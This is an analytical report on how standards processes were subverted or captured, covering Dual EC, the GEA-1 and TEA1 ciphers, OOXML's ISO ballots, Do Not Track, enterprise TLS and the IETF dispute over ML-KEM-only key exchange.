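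According to the briefing minutes, NIST recognized that it had asked itself "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that *could* have one. Answering the first question requires judging a colleague's honesty, which few committee members want to do aloud. The second question is purely technical, and NIST already knew enough to answer it in 2005.

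### From an unpopular option to working products

More than 50 certified cryptographic modules included Dual EC, even though academic cryptographers regarded it as dead by the end of 2007 because it was slow, biased and publicly suspect. It was also the default generator in BSAFE, a software library that the security company RSA sold to other developers. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. RSA denied having knowingly adopted a flawed generator.

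Researchers including Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen tested the attack in 2014 on TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. They did not have the real d, so they replaced the points in each library with a pair whose d they knew. On a cluster of 16 processors, they needed at most about two and a half seconds to break a connection that used the C version of BSAFE. The Java version took up to 64 minutes. Microsoft's library took about an hour if they had seen an earlier connection and three hours otherwise. Most of the difference came from how many consecutive random bytes each library exposed. OpenSSL, a widely used free library, had passed certification with a version of Dual EC that could not run because of a bug.

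A proposed addition to TLS would have cut the attacker's work by a factor of about 65,000. A 2008 draft submitted to the IETF, which an NSA employee co-wrote and the Defense Department funded, proposed that both sides of a connection send more random data unencrypted. The stated reason was that the existing 224 bits were too few, which Bernstein and colleagues reject as baseless. The IETF never standardised the addition, but BSAFE offered it as an option.

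On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA was deliberately weakening encryption standards. Kostyuk and Landau note that the *Times* made clear it meant Dual EC, though it did not at first name it. Within days, NIST advised everyone to stop using the algorithm. It issued a draft without Dual EC in April 2014, and Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* dates the final withdrawal to 24 June 2015. That was almost nine years after publication and ten after Ferguson's warning to X9.

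Juniper, a maker of network equipment, used Dual EC in its NetScreen firewalls with a Q of its own choosing. In December 2015 the company announced finding unauthorised code in the firewalls' software. Researchers who compared versions of the software found that somebody had replaced Juniper's Q with a different one in 2012. A second generator should have scrambled Dual EC's output before it left the device, but a programming error skipped that step. Anyone who knew the d for the new Q could therefore decrypt customers' private connections. An intruder could gain this access without the NSA's secret, by changing that one constant. Felten had warned in 2014 that the suspected NSA trapdoors also weakened users' protection against criminals and foreign intelligence services.

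### What is known about the NSA's intent

Much of the case against the NSA is documented. Kelsey confirms that the agency supplied both the algorithm and the points. Johnson's email shows that the agency rejected a safer way to choose Q and restricted discussion of the idea. Its reply to Ferguson's warning shows that it knew about the trapdoor by 2005. One of the leaked documents describes a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. The *Times* also reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness, and that the agency privately called its effort at ISO "a challenge in finesse".

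Nobody has published d, so the claim that the NSA kept it remains an inference. The claim that the NSA used d to read real traffic is also an inference.

Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use, expected nobody else to adopt something so ugly and slow, and was happy for others to choose their own points. This would explain why the NSA wanted its own points to stay in the standard, but not why it restricted discussion of a safer Q or why, if the Reuters report is right, it paid a company to make the generator a default for commercial customers. Felten concluded that an NSA trapdoor was "highly likely". The evidence supports that conclusion and makes Dual EC a strong case of subversion, though it is not proof.

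### GEA-1: a 64-bit cipher with 40 bits of strength

Dual EC's secret probably stayed within one agency. European telecommunications standards contain weaknesses that more of the people involved knew about.

In 1998 ETSI's expert group on security algorithms, known as SAGE, designed a cipher for GPRS, the data service of second-generation mobile phones. According to ETSI's *Report on the specification, evaluation and usage of the GSM GPRS Encryption* (1998), six organisations spent 429 working days on the project, with one team designing the cipher and another evaluating it. The key had 64 bits. The design criteria required the cipher to be "generally exportable" under the rules of the time and as strong as those rules allowed, but the public report does not state how strong an exportable cipher could be. All six organisations checked with their national authorities that the design could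 be exported, and declared its security adequate for its purpose. ETSI kept the specification confidential, and SAGE kept the evaluation to itself.

The GEA-1 specification stayed secret until an anonymous source gave it to academic researchers. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Stennes, Rotella and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker could break GEA-1 in about 2^40 steps. Trying every 64-bit key would take 2^64 steps, about 17 million times as many.

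The weakness is in how the cipher sets itself up. GEA-1 fills three registers, A, B and C, from a 64-bit starting value, and combines their outputs into a keystream, the string of bits that it mixes with the message. A and C together hold 64 bits and ought to take about 2^64 different combinations of values. In GEA-1 they take only 2^40. Leurent (2022), in *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2*, sets out the attack:

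1. Capture a message whose beginning is predictable and work out about 65 bits of its keystream.
2. Calculate the output of register B for all 2^32 values it can hold, and store the results in a table.
3. For each of the 2^40 possible pairs of A and C, calculate what B must have contributed, and look it up in the table.
4. When an entry matches, all three registers are known, and the key follows from them.

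The table needs 44.5 GiB of memory, which was a lot in 1998 and is now within reach of a good desktop computer.

No designer has publicly admitted to weakening GEA-1, so the argument for intent is statistical. The researchers generated a million random designs of the same type. Even the weakest left A and C with 2^55 combinations, more than 30,000 times as many as in GEA-1. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021) quotes Christof Beierle, one of the researchers, comparing the odds of such an accident to those of winning the German lottery twice in a row. French rules at the time allowed the export of 40-bit cryptography, which matches GEA-1's real strength, and ETSI's written requirements said the algorithm had to be exportable. Together, these facts make an accident very hard to believe.

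The team also broke the successor, GEA-2, in about 2^45 steps, but its weakness appears to be unintentional. *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2* notes that the attack needed 12,800 bits of known keystream, which is hard to collect, and that nobody found a deliberate flaw.

Mobile phone standards banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but the Bochum team still found it in current Android phones and iPhones in 2021. The researchers saw little remaining danger, because most traffic had moved to newer networks and had further layers of encryption. In response to their findings, ETSI decided to drop GEA-2 as well.

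### TEA1: an 80-bit key cut to 32

In 1995, ETSI standardised TETRA, a radio system for police forces, armies, railways and power companies. More than 100 countries use it. Its designers provided four secret ciphers with 80-bit keys. TEA2 was for European emergency services and TEA3 for those elsewhere, while TEA1 and TEA4 were for commercial use and restricted exports. Some police and military users outside Europe also got TEA1.

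Midnight Blue, a Dutch security company, extracted the ciphers from a Motorola radio and published its findings in 2023. Midnight Blue's *TETRA:BURST* reports that TEA1 contains a computational step whose only purpose is to weaken the key. The cipher compresses the 80-bit key into a 32-bit register before encrypting. An attacker can therefore try the register's 2^32 values, about 4.3 billion, which takes a modern laptop less than a minute. With the correct value, the attacker can listen in and may also be able to send false commands, for example to open a circuit breaker in an electrical substation.

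ETSI and TCCA, the industry association for such networks, rejected the word "backdoor" in a joint response reported in Critical Comms' *ETSI and TCCA*. Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, gave the journalist Kim Zetter a fuller defence in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He said that a cipher with 80 bits of real strength "wouldn't be exportable", and he thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. Midnight Blue answered the claim about 32 bits by running the attack on a consumer laptop from 1998.

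According to Murgatroyd, SAGE designed the cipher with help from government authorities, and some of SAGE's members worked for governments. He said the TETRA project team learned of the shortened key only when SAGE delivered the software. An ETSI spokeswoman said that vendors knew and could have advised their customers. Crypto Museum cites a developer who says the reduction was a condition of export approval, formed part of the specification and was plain to see in the code. At least some US officials also seem to have known. A leaked 2006 diplomatic cable about Italian sales to Iran described the radios' encryption as "less than 40-bits", according to Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023). Customers could find out only if a vendor told them. Murgatroyd suggested that the existence of several ciphers should have warned buyers that some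 were weaker, but accepted Zetter's reply that vendors offer customers only the cipher they are allowed to buy.

The export rules explain why TEA1 was weak but not why ETSI advertised an 80-bit key. Alich, Askeland and colleagues point out in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* that an openly declared 32-bit key would have satisfied the same rules. They consider it debatable whether "backdoor" is the right word, since anyone who reads the algorithm can see the reduction. TEA1 has no secret number like Dual EC's d, so every attacker who learns the design can exploit it equally well. It is still subversion, even though the designers' motive was to comply with export law, because they weakened the cipher on purpose and ETSI withheld that fact from the people who relied on it.

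Alich and colleagues also looked for a hidden weakness in TEA3. They found that its 80-bit key register splits into two 40-bit parts, which is highly unusual and looks at first like sabotage. One of its lookup tables also has a defect that a competent designer would normally avoid. They could not turn either oddity into a practical attack. When Zetter asked about the table, Murgatroyd said that British government cryptographers had found no problem with it, but this would not reassure anyone who suspects governments of asking for the weakness. Gregor Leander, an academic cryptographer who later co-wrote the TEA3 analysis, had examined the table independently and also thought it could not be exploited. Strange design choices are a good reason to investigate, but they do not prove that anyone planted a weakness.

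### Deceiving a committee and deceiving the public

If the inference about the NSA is right, one participant deceived the committees that standardised Dual EC. Most members of X9, ISO and NIST wanted a secure generator and would have been worse off approving a weak one. With GEA-1 and TEA1, the expert group itself almost certainly knew about the weakness, and ETSI's secrecy kept it from the public. SAGE told the TETRA project team nothing during the design work, but after delivery the team kept the secret from users.

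A deceived committee can protect itself if it has its own experts and is willing to act on their doubts. NIST lacked the experts, but it published its text, and outsiders found both flaws within 14 months. NIST would have avoided the affair if it had listened to them. More expertise would not have helped with GEA-1 or TEA1. SAGE consisted of cryptographers and had a separate evaluation team, which judged the cipher against a goal that users never saw. Outsiders could not object because they could not read the text, so the weakness in GEA-1 stayed hidden for 23 years and the one in TEA1 for 28.

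Secrecy inside a committee also makes responsibility hard to assign. Governments wanted weak encryption in exported equipment, SAGE supplied it, vendors sold the equipment, and each could say that telling customers was somebody else's job. Murgatroyd told Zetter that ETSI kept the algorithms secret on the "strong recommendation" of governments. He conceded that ETSI could publish them without government approval, and could not say why it had not.

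In 2024 ETSI published the old ciphers, along with three replacements that it had introduced in 2022 and at first also kept secret. Alich and colleagues report that one of the replacements, TEA7, takes a 192-bit key but has an effective strength of 56 bits, a larger gap than in TEA1. However, anyone can now read the specification and calculate the cipher's effective strength, so a buyer with a competent adviser no longer has to rely on the vendor's claims.

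## Packed votes, delay and change of forum

The weaknesses in Dual EC, GEA-1 and TEA1 depended on someone hiding a technical fact. A company can also get its way without hiding such a fact, by bringing in new voters, letting an argument run until the other side leaves, or taking a rejected proposal to another standards body.

### How OOXML reached ISO

Microsoft long kept the details of its Office file formats secret, so rival programs had trouble opening Word and Excel files correctly. Its competitors Sun Microsystems and IBM backed an open alternative, the OpenDocument Format (ODF), which ISO approved in May 2006 with no votes against. *Gouverner la standardisation par les changements d'arène* (Diaz, Dudouet and colleagues, 2009) explains that the approval alarmed Microsoft because European public administrations buy a great deal of office software, and the ISO label gave them a reason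 to ask for ODF.

Microsoft had meanwhile submitted its own format, Office Open XML (OOXML), to Ecma International, an industry association. Ecma approved it in December 2006 by 20 votes to 1, with IBM against. Ecma then sent the text to JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, which now also oversees the AI subcommittee, SC 42.

Ecma submitted OOXML through the fast track, which lets certain industry bodies put a finished specification straight to a vote of the national bodies, skipping the working group and the committee draft. OOXML was about 6,000 pages long. National bodies had 30 days to report contradictions with existing standards, and 20 responded. All national bodies then had five months to study the text and vote.

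### The two ballots

OOXML had to meet ISO's usual thresholds of two-thirds in favour and no more than a quarter against, not counting abstentions. The draft missed both thresholds in September 2007. After a meeting on the comments, countries had 30 days to change their votes, and ISO (2008) announced that the draft now met both.

| | September 2007 | March 2008 | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members: yes, no, abstain | 17, 15, 9 | 24, 8, 9 | |
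| Share of their votes in favour | 53% | 75% | At least 66.7% |
| All national bodies: yes, no, abstain | 51, 18, 18 | 61, 10, 16 | |
| Share of all votes against | 26% | 14% | At most 25% |

In the six months before the first ballot, the number of participating members rose from 30 to 41, according to Computerworld's *Critics*. The eleven newcomers were Côte d'Ivoire, Cyprus, Ecuador, Jamaica, Lebanon, Malta, Pakistan, Trinidad and Tobago, Turkey, Uruguay and Venezuela. Nine of them voted yes, Ecuador voted no, and Trinidad and Tobago abstained. Without them, the participating members would have voted 14 to 8 against the draft, with 36% in favour.

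Andy Updegrove, a lawyer whose firm represents OASIS, the consortium that developed ODF, called this the most "far-reaching" example of "playing the system" for one company's benefit. He also reported in *P Country Upgrades Continue* (2007) that SC 34, the subcommittee that would handle the comments on OOXML, had grown from 23 members to 48 in eight months. The timing suggests that somebody was recruiting countries, but it does not show who approached each one.

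But the newcomers did not decide the final result. By March 2008, eight of them supported the draft, two opposed it and one abstained. Without these eleven, the vote would have been 16 to 6, or 73% in favour, which is still enough to pass. OOXML passed because seven established members changed their votes from no to yes: the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Japan, South Korea, Norway and the United Kingdom. If any three of them had voted no again, the draft would have failed, with 21 of 32 votes in favour.

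Why they switched is disputed. ISO credits the changes made in February 2008 at a five-day meeting in Geneva on the countries' comments. Countries had sent in 3,500 comments, or just over 1,000 after duplicates were removed. The delegates discussed the ones that countries had marked as priorities and voted on the rest without discussion.

Diaz and colleagues put more weight on lobbying. In France, which moved from no to abstention, participants told them about political instructions to officials, dinner invitations, persuasive phone calls to executives and threats over jobs. These accounts are anonymous, and Microsoft's French managers had themselves complained of outside pressure and last-minute voters on the other side. In Norway, the national body's administrators changed the vote from no to yes against the wishes of most of the committee.

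The second test also counted votes from countries with no standing in JTC 1, even as observers. Sixteen of them voted, and 15 ended up in favour. The draft would have met this test in 2008 without their votes.

The recruitment also caused trouble after the vote. In *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34*, Updegrove reported that the subcommittee's other projects had stalled because many of its new voting members were not returning their ballots. Countries with a lasting interest in document formats would presumably have kept voting.

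### The annulled vote in Sweden

The clearest evidence of recruitment comes from Sweden, where companies and other organisations vote in a national working group to decide the country's position. BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007) reports that 23 new members joined shortly before the vote, some only the day before, at a cost of roughly €2,000 each. The group then approved OOXML by 25 votes to 6, with 3 abstentions. According to The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007), people expected the format to lose until the newcomers arrived.

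It then emerged that a Microsoft employee had e-mailed two partner companies, asking them to join and mentioning marketing help and extra support in return. Jason Matusow, who directed Microsoft's standards policy, said in Microsoft's *Open XML* that the employee had withdrawn the offer within hours, that Microsoft had reported it to the Swedish institute, and that it had not affected the vote. Matusow acknowledged that Microsoft had encouraged other partners to join but pointed out that the rules allowed this. IBM had called many of the same companies to urge a no vote, and Google had also joined late.

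The Register's *SIS nixes OOXML approval* (2007) explains that the institute annulled the result because it had evidence that one participant had voted more than once. The e-mail and the new members were not the reason. There was no time to vote again before the international deadline, so Sweden abstained. OOXML would have failed both tests in the first ballot even if Sweden had voted yes. But without the double vote, the institute would have had no procedural reason to reject the result, even though the 23 newcomers were numerous enough to decide it by themselves.

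### The appeals and Microsoft's defence

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. South Africa complained that delegates in Geneva had discussed only 67 of Ecma's 1,027 responses to comments. It also objected that large multinationals could influence many national bodies, whose block votes then overrode other countries' legitimate concerns.

In a memo reproduced in Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008), the heads of ISO and IEC advised their boards to reject all four appeals. They had good answers on several points. The delegates in Geneva had themselves agreed, by 29 votes to none with 2 abstentions, to vote on the responses they had not discussed. Countries confirmed their votes without a final text, but the fast-track rules did not require one.

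Their answer to the broader complaints was weaker. Critics said that countries had to read too much in too little time and that multinationals had dominated the process. The two heads replied that, as long as everyone had followed the rules, these were matters for the national bodies, which had given their judgement by voting. This reply does not address complaints about how those votes came about.

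An appeal needed the support of two-thirds of the voting members of each organisation's board to get a hearing. Updegrove's *Detailed IEC Voting Results on OOXML Appeals* (2008) found that at most five of IEC's 15 board members wanted to take any one appeal further. The boards dismissed all four appeals in August 2008, and the standard appeared that November as ISO/IEC 29500.

Microsoft defended itself in *Ecma Office Open XML Document Format Appears to Win Approval* (2008), citing 14 months of intensive review and the support of 86% of the national bodies that voted. ISO added that its rules set no page limit for fast-track texts and that the market could choose between two formats. Microsoft's opponents also had commercial interests. IBM, for example, sells services built around software, so it gains when file formats are free for anyone to use.

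Much of this defence is sound. OOXML cleared the threshold without the new members, and lobbying established members is ordinary influence unless it involves bribes or threats. The charge of procedural capture is strongest for the Swedish vote and the fast track, which left thousands of pages without the usual expert debate.

Microsoft's handling of the compromise also counts against it. The revised standard had a Strict version, which national bodies would control, and a Transitional version for old documents. Alex Brown, who had chaired the Geneva meeting, wrote two years later in *Microsoft Fails the Standards Test* that this division had let countries vote yes in good conscience. He complained that the forthcoming Office 2010 would still save new files in the Transitional version, which was close to the format countries had rejected in 2007.

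### Two limits in US antitrust law

In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered a packed meeting of the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many states and cities adopt as law. Indian Head wanted the code to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit, including Allied, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. One was the wife of an Allied sales director. Group leaders directed the recruits with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board found that the steel makers had circumvented its rules without breaking them, but the Court held that Allied could still be liable under antitrust law for the standard's effect on the market. Companies can still argue their case with accurate technical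 evidence, but they have no antitrust immunity if they stack a private standards body with people who share their interest in restraining competition.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) concerned the interpretation of an existing standard. Hydrolevel sold a device that shuts off a boiler when the water runs low, and it had just won a customer from the dominant supplier, McDonnell & Miller. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the society's boiler subcommittee. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a question to the society about devices with a time delay, such as Hydrolevel's. The society passed the question to the chairman, who drafted a reply suggesting that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then showed the reply, on the society's letterhead, to potential customers. The Court held the society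 liable, even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it, because the men had acted with the apparent authority of their positions. A standards body therefore has a financial reason to check who answers questions in its name.

These rulings protect competitors better than they protect the public. Indian Head and Hydrolevel could each point to lost sales. If AI developers packed a vote to weaken a testing requirement that applied to all of them, no excluded rival would have an obvious reason to sue.

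### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a signal that a browser could attach to every request for a web page, asking sites not to track the user across the web. Browsers could easily send the signal, but it was useless unless websites agreed on how to respond. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, set up a working group in September 2011 to settle this. The group's members included browser makers, advertising companies, privacy groups and academics. The US Federal Trade Commission had called for such a mechanism in 2010, so advertisers had reason to fear a law if they stayed away.

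Privacy advocates wanted advertising networks that received the signal to stop collecting people's browsing histories. The advertisers offered to stop using the histories to choose ads, but wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as market research, measuring ads and detecting fraud. The two sides also disagreed about default settings. When Microsoft announced in 2012 that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal unless users turned it off, advertisers argued that the signal no longer expressed anyone's choice and that they could ignore it.

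In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected a proposal from the advertising industry as the basis for further work. That did not end the deadlock, and several people left within weeks:

- Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who had helped to develop Do Not Track, resigned at the end of July. Mayer's resignation letter counted 10 meetings in person, 78 conference calls and 7,148 e-mails, and said the group still had not settled its main disagreements.
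- Peter Swire, one of the chairs, left in August to join a White House review of government surveillance.
- The Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of US trade groups, withdrew in September. It said that the group could not produce a workable standard and that it would pursue its own approach.

The remaining members continued for more than five years. In January 2019 W3C closed the group and published its two documents, one defining the signal and one setting out what sites should do on receiving it, as Notes, a status that carries no endorsement as a standard. According to the Note on the signal, too few browsers and websites had adopted the system to justify going further. The system also gave users less assurance than before, because a site could reply by naming whichever set of compliance rules it claimed to follow. Apple removed the setting from Safari later that year because trackers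 could use the signal to help identify people.

Good arguments support the view that nobody captured the group, because it had no consensus to capture. Privacy advocates wanted to stop a practice that advertisers earned money from, and no wording could have satisfied both. The charter called for better privacy and user control but did not settle what counted as tracking. The chairs also ruled against the industry at the decisive moment, which would have been unlikely if the industry had captured the process.

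The lack of agreement hurt the privacy groups more than the advertisers. Advertisers could keep collecting data without a standard, while each extra year took up more of the privacy groups' time and gave the pressure for a law longer to fade. In the war of attrition that Farrell and Simcoe describe, the side that loses less by waiting can hold out longer. This makes delay a plausible strategy, but an advertiser who sincerely thought the proposals unworkable would have behaved in much the same way. The public record supports the conclusion that the process failed and that advertisers benefited, but it does not show that they captured the process.

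### Passive decryption and TLS 1.3

Older versions of the web encryption protocol TLS let a server use the same private key to set up every connection. Anyone with a copy of that key could record the traffic and decrypt it later. TLS 1.3 normally prevents this by having both sides create temporary keys for each connection and delete them afterwards. Someone who steals the server's long-term key still cannot read earlier connections, a property called forward secrecy.

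Banks and other large organisations had built their monitoring on the old method. They copied traffic inside their data centres to separate devices, which held the servers' keys and could decrypt it without slowing the connection. They used the decrypted traffic to find faults, detect fraud and malware, and keep records for regulators. In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology division of a US financial trade group, asked the IETF's TLS working group to keep the old key exchange in the new version. Companies could instead have decrypted traffic at extra points along the way or collected the temporary keys from every server, but they considered these options too costly and complicated across thousands of machines.

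The cryptographer Kenny Paterson replied on the mailing list that the group was "trying to build a more secure internet" and that the request came very late. Others pointed out that companies could keep using TLS 1.2 on their own networks. The more basic objection was that nobody could confine the feature to data centres, so a government or an internet provider could use it as easily as a bank.

Supporters of the enterprises then tried two other designs:

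1. In July 2017 Matthew Green and colleagues proposed that a server reuse one "temporary" key for a long period and give a copy to its monitoring devices. An ordinary browser would not notice the difference.
2. In October 2017 Russ Housley and Ralph Droms proposed an option that worked only if the browser or other client agreed to it. Opponents replied that servers could refuse to talk to clients that said no, which would make the agreement meaningless.

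At a meeting in London in March 2018, the working group did not reach consensus to take up the second design. The IETF published TLS 1.3 that August without either design. The same working group later split over the post-quantum encryption method ML-KEM.

Two months later ETSI's cybersecurity committee published a variant called Enterprise TLS, or eTLS. It used the method from the 2017 proposal, in which the server keeps and shares a long-lived key. It worked with ordinary TLS 1.3 clients. The server's certificate was supposed to carry a notice that others might be able to decrypt the connection, but a normal browser would not look for it. The IETF objected that the name sounded like a version of TLS, and in 2019 ETSI renamed the protocol Enterprise Transport Security. The US government's database of software vulnerabilities lists the protocol because it lacks forward secrecy for each session.

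This is a clear case of forum shopping, or taking a proposal that one standards body has refused to another that is more likely to accept it. It was not subversion, because ETSI published the design and said what it was for. The enterprises can also fairly argue that they had a real operational need and that the IETF was not the only body entitled to meet it. But the person at the other end of the connection relies on the IETF's promise of forward secrecy and has no practical way of knowing that the server has dropped it. The 2022 change to ETSI's voting rules would not have prevented this, because it covers only work that the European Commission has requested.

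OOXML also moved between bodies, though no standards body had refused it before it reached Ecma. Diaz and colleagues consider such moves a normal part of competition in computing, and they say Sun and IBM moved first by taking ODF from OASIS to ISO. Large companies can send staff to all of these bodies. The national agencies that vote at ISO don't take part in the consortia where many specifications begin, so they often know less about a text than the companies asking them to approve it.

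### The rules that made each tactic possible

Packing worked because new members got a full vote immediately. A country could join JTC 1 as a participating member days before a ballot, and a company could join the Swedish group the day before, even if neither had done any of the work. The men in *Hydrolevel* did not need extra votes because the society let a subcommittee chairman draft its answer to a question he had helped write.

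Delay favoured the advertisers at W3C because the standard needed agreement and tracking could continue in the meantime. Forum shopping is possible because no general rule obliges one standards body to respect another's rejection of a design, or even to explain why it decided differently. ETSI, for example, had to give up the name eTLS but could keep the design the IETF had turned down.

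## The dispute over consensus on post-quantum encryption at the IETF

The TLS working group, which turned down the banks' request for readable traffic, has been arguing since April 2025 about a draft that would let web connections rely on a new encryption method, ML-KEM, without an older method to protect them if it fails. Everyone agrees on what the draft does, and most of the argument has been on a public mailing list. Any capture would have happened in public, which makes this a harder test case than Dual EC or OOXML.

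### ML-KEM alone or in a hybrid

Before two computers can encrypt their traffic, they have to agree on a secret key over a connection that others may be reading. TLS has usually done this with elliptic curves. Each side multiplies a public point by a secret number and sends the result, and both can then calculate the same secret point. An eavesdropper would have to undo one of the multiplications. No published method lets an ordinary computer do this at the usual key sizes, though a large quantum computer could. Nobody has built one yet, but an attacker can record traffic today and decrypt it once somebody does.

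ML-KEM is meant to withstand quantum computers. NIST standardised it in August 2024 after a public competition that lasted several years. Its public key is roughly a long list of linear equations with a small random error in each. Without the errors, school algebra would give the solution. With them, nobody knows a practical way to find it. In TLS, the exchange works like this:

1. The client sends a fresh ML-KEM public key.
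2. The server picks a random value, locks it with that key and sends it back.
3. The client unlocks it with the matching private key, and both sides derive their encryption key from it.

A hybrid runs the elliptic-curve exchange alongside ML-KEM and mixes both secrets into the final key. The IESG (Internet Engineering Steering Group, the IETF's technical leadership) describes the goal as security even if someone defeats all but one of the components. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone breaks ML-KEM while the data still matters, and a 20% chance for the curve. If the two risks are independent, the hybrid has a 1% chance of failing, compared with 5% for ML-KEM alone. The elliptic-curve exchange adds 32 bytes to messages that are already more than a thousand bytes long.

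Daniel J. Bernstein, the cryptographer who co-wrote the history of Dual EC, leads the opposition to the draft. In *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus*, Bernstein (2026) cites SIKE, an earlier post-quantum method that protected tens of millions of real connections in an experiment. Researchers later broke SIKE keys in 11 seconds. The connections stayed protected against ordinary computers only because each also had an elliptic-curve layer. He adds that researchers have since broken 48% of the 69 methods in the first round of NIST's competition. That figure overstates the risk to ML-KEM, which survived the scrutiny and won, but it shows how often experts misjudge new designs.

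The IETF's steering group (IESG, 2026) approved a set of hybrids as a proposed standard on 11 February 2026. Latacora's *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that, among the 10,000 most popular sites, six in ten of those that responded use the main hybrid, X25519MLKEM768. The dispute is about whether the IETF should also publish instructions for using ML-KEM by itself.

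### The adoption call and the appeals

On 1 April 2025 two of the working group's chairs, Sean Turner and Joseph Salowey, asked whether the group should adopt the draft as its own work. The third chair, Deirdre Connolly, had written the draft and stood aside. Two weeks later Turner announced that the call for adoption had passed.

Paul Wouters, the area director who supervised the group for the IESG, published a count on the IETF mailing list that November. He counted 30 participants, of whom 23 supported adoption, 6 opposed it and 1 was ambivalent. Connolly was among the supporters, and the opponents included Rich Salz, who wrote the draft revision of the IETF's working group rules. Bernstein says Wouters' numbers are slightly wrong.

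Bernstein challenged the result within days. Appeals at the IETF go from the chairs to the area directors, then to the IESG, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). By Bernstein's own account, the first complaints failed on their form:

- In June 2025 Wouters declined to consider the content of the complaint.
- On 1 October the IESG rejected one of Wouters' reasons but accepted another, that a particular paragraph made the complaint invalid. Bernstein removed the paragraph.
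- On 7 October Wouters refused the new version because it did not follow a format set out in an IESG statement. The statement was dated 1 October, and Bernstein found no sign that anyone had announced it before the new version went in. Wouters also refused a third version, which Bernstein filed on 13 October to meet the new demands.
- In January 2026 the IESG refused a further complaint because it consisted of a link to an outside website. Bernstein had used a link because the IETF's mail system holds back long messages.

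On 1 November 2025 the IESG asked Wouters whether the chairs had been right to find rough consensus, and Wouters said the same day that they had. By then Bernstein had waited more than six months for a ruling on the April decision, and Wouters had already refused three versions of the complaint. Bernstein had asked both area directors to step aside over conflicts of interest, but neither did.

On 17 October the chairs had also placed Bernstein's messages to the list under moderation for 30 days, citing "disruptive behavior". Bernstein (2026), in *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus*, says that two later complaints never appeared on the list. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, says that the IAB denied Bernstein's most recent appeal on 30 June 2026.

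### Three last calls

A working group last call asks whether a text is ready for publication. The chairs issued three for this draft.

| Call | For | Against | Who counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption, April 2025 | 23 | 6, and 1 ambivalent | Wouters | Chairs find consensus to adopt |
| First last call, November 2025 | Fewer than in April | More than in April | Bernstein, who gives no figures | Chairs find no consensus to publish the text as it stood |
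| Second last call, February 2026 | 21 | 22 | Bernstein | Chairs later issue a third call |
| Third last call, 24 June to 8 July 2026 | "roughly 7/10" of a selected group | Not published | Chairs | Chairs find rough consensus |

At least one of the 22 objectors in February had supported adoption in 2025, so the group was not just the six who objected in the adoption call plus people new to the dispute.

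Salowey announced the July finding on the 19th. Ivezic, a quantum security consultant, reports that more people supported publication than opposed it, but that Salowey said raw numbers could not establish rough consensus. The chairs had therefore looked at existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise, and the figure of seven in ten refers to them. Hours later Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's post-quantum team and had objected to the draft in February, asked for the numbers and the method. Salowey replied that the emails were public, that no threshold defines rough consensus, and that the chairs "do not intend to release any further detailed analysis".

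The chairs requested publication on 28 July (IETF, 2026). The IESG then invited comments from the whole IETF until 13 August (IESG, *Last Call*, 2026). The security reviewer, Melnikov, rated the text "Ready" (*draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09 ietf last call Secdir review*). An editor's copy from September is still labelled an Internet-Draft (Connolly, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, 2026), and the IESG does not seem to have announced a decision by early December. It had already approved a sister draft on 8 July (IESG, *Document Action*, 2026). That draft covers ML-DSA, a post-quantum method for digital signatures, and Bernstein had filed a complaint about it too.

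### The critics' case

Bernstein mainly accuses the NSA of "trying to buy IETF endorsement of weakened cryptography". The NSA sets the rules for the cryptography in US military purchasing. Its current list for classified and military systems, CNSA 2.0, names ML-KEM as the only general-purpose method for agreeing on keys, and suppliers want a published specification to build to. The NSA does not have to persuade anyone on the mailing list if its suppliers' engineers already have a commercial reason to support the draft. Bernstein also points out that one NSA programme for protecting classified data requires two independent layers of encryption, in case one fails.

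The sister draft gave the critics more evidence. Bernstein counted 37 supporters and 14 objectors in its last call, and says that most of the supporters worked for the NSA's suppliers. Another supporter was an NSA employee whose name had never appeared on the list before. The chairs put the ratio at almost 4 to 1, while Bernstein's figures give 2.6 to 1. The difference depends mostly on whether one counts three people who objected before the call opened and Bernstein's own objection, which the chairs had kept off the list.

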